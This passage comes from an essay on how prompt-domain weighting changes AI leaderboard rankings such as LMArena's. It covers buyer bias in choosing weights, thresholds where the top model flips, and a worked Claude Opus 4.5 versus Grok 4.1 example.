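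However, vendors can already do this with Arena's separate leaderboards, and a fixed overall ranking also favors some vendors. If the mix is published, readers can at least see when a vendor has put 90% of the weight on coding. Changing the weights also cannot put model A ahead of model B if B wins in every domain.

A buyer who wants to justify a decision already made is a harder case. Jung and colleagues warn that users may choose weights that reflect narrow goals or their organization's biases. In their study, the participant working on math education saw that a MiniMax model did badly at comparing decimals, but decided that this mattered less because students could probably do it themselves. That may well be right, but a team that already preferred MiniMax could have made the same argument just as plausibly.

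The best protection against a biased ranking is for buyers to set the weights for question types before looking at the results, preferably from a random sample of their own prompts. A public leaderboard still needs a default mix, which it should state next to the ranking.

### Reporting where the order changes

A leaderboard can also avoid much of the argument over which mix to use by reporting which mixes put each model first. In the three-domain example with writing held at 30%, A leads once coding passes about 29% of the mix. A reader whose use is 10% coding should choose B and one at 50% should choose A, so they don't have to agree on a single mix.

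A leads if coding is more than a third of the mix, and B leads if it is less than a quarter, however the rest is divided. The share of writing affects which model leads only when coding is between those values.

The threshold is uncertain because the win rates are uncertain. With the example's 10,000 votes and writing at 30% of the mix, B is clearly ahead when coding is below about 22%, and A is clearly ahead when coding is above about 35%. Between those two values, we can't tell from the votes which model is ahead.

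The smallest shift in the prompt mix that would erase a lead also shows, in a single number, how fragile that lead is. On the observed mix, A wins 51.9% of battles, and the smallest shift that would erase its lead moves 11% of the prompts from coding to writing. In the robust lottery, $\rho$ measures distance the same way. A leaderboard could print this number beside the confidence interval, so readers know how much their own prompts can differ from the observed mix before the order might change.

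Arena's text leaderboard has about 91,000 pairs of models, far too many to list a threshold for each. Arena could show thresholds for neighboring models near the top and publish every pair's results and vote counts in each domain, so that readers could calculate the other thresholds.

In LMArena's scores from December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was 5 points behind Grok 4.1 across all prompts but 105 points ahead on expert prompts, which were about 5.5% of the total. A rough calculation from these scores suggests that Opus would win about 48% of battles against Grok on other prompts and 65% on expert ones, so it would overtake Grok once expert prompts passed about 10% of the mix. Opus's expert score was probably too high, but if its real lead on expert prompts was half as large, the threshold would be only about 14%. Expert prompts would probably make up well over 14% of the questions from a law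 firm or a research laboratory.
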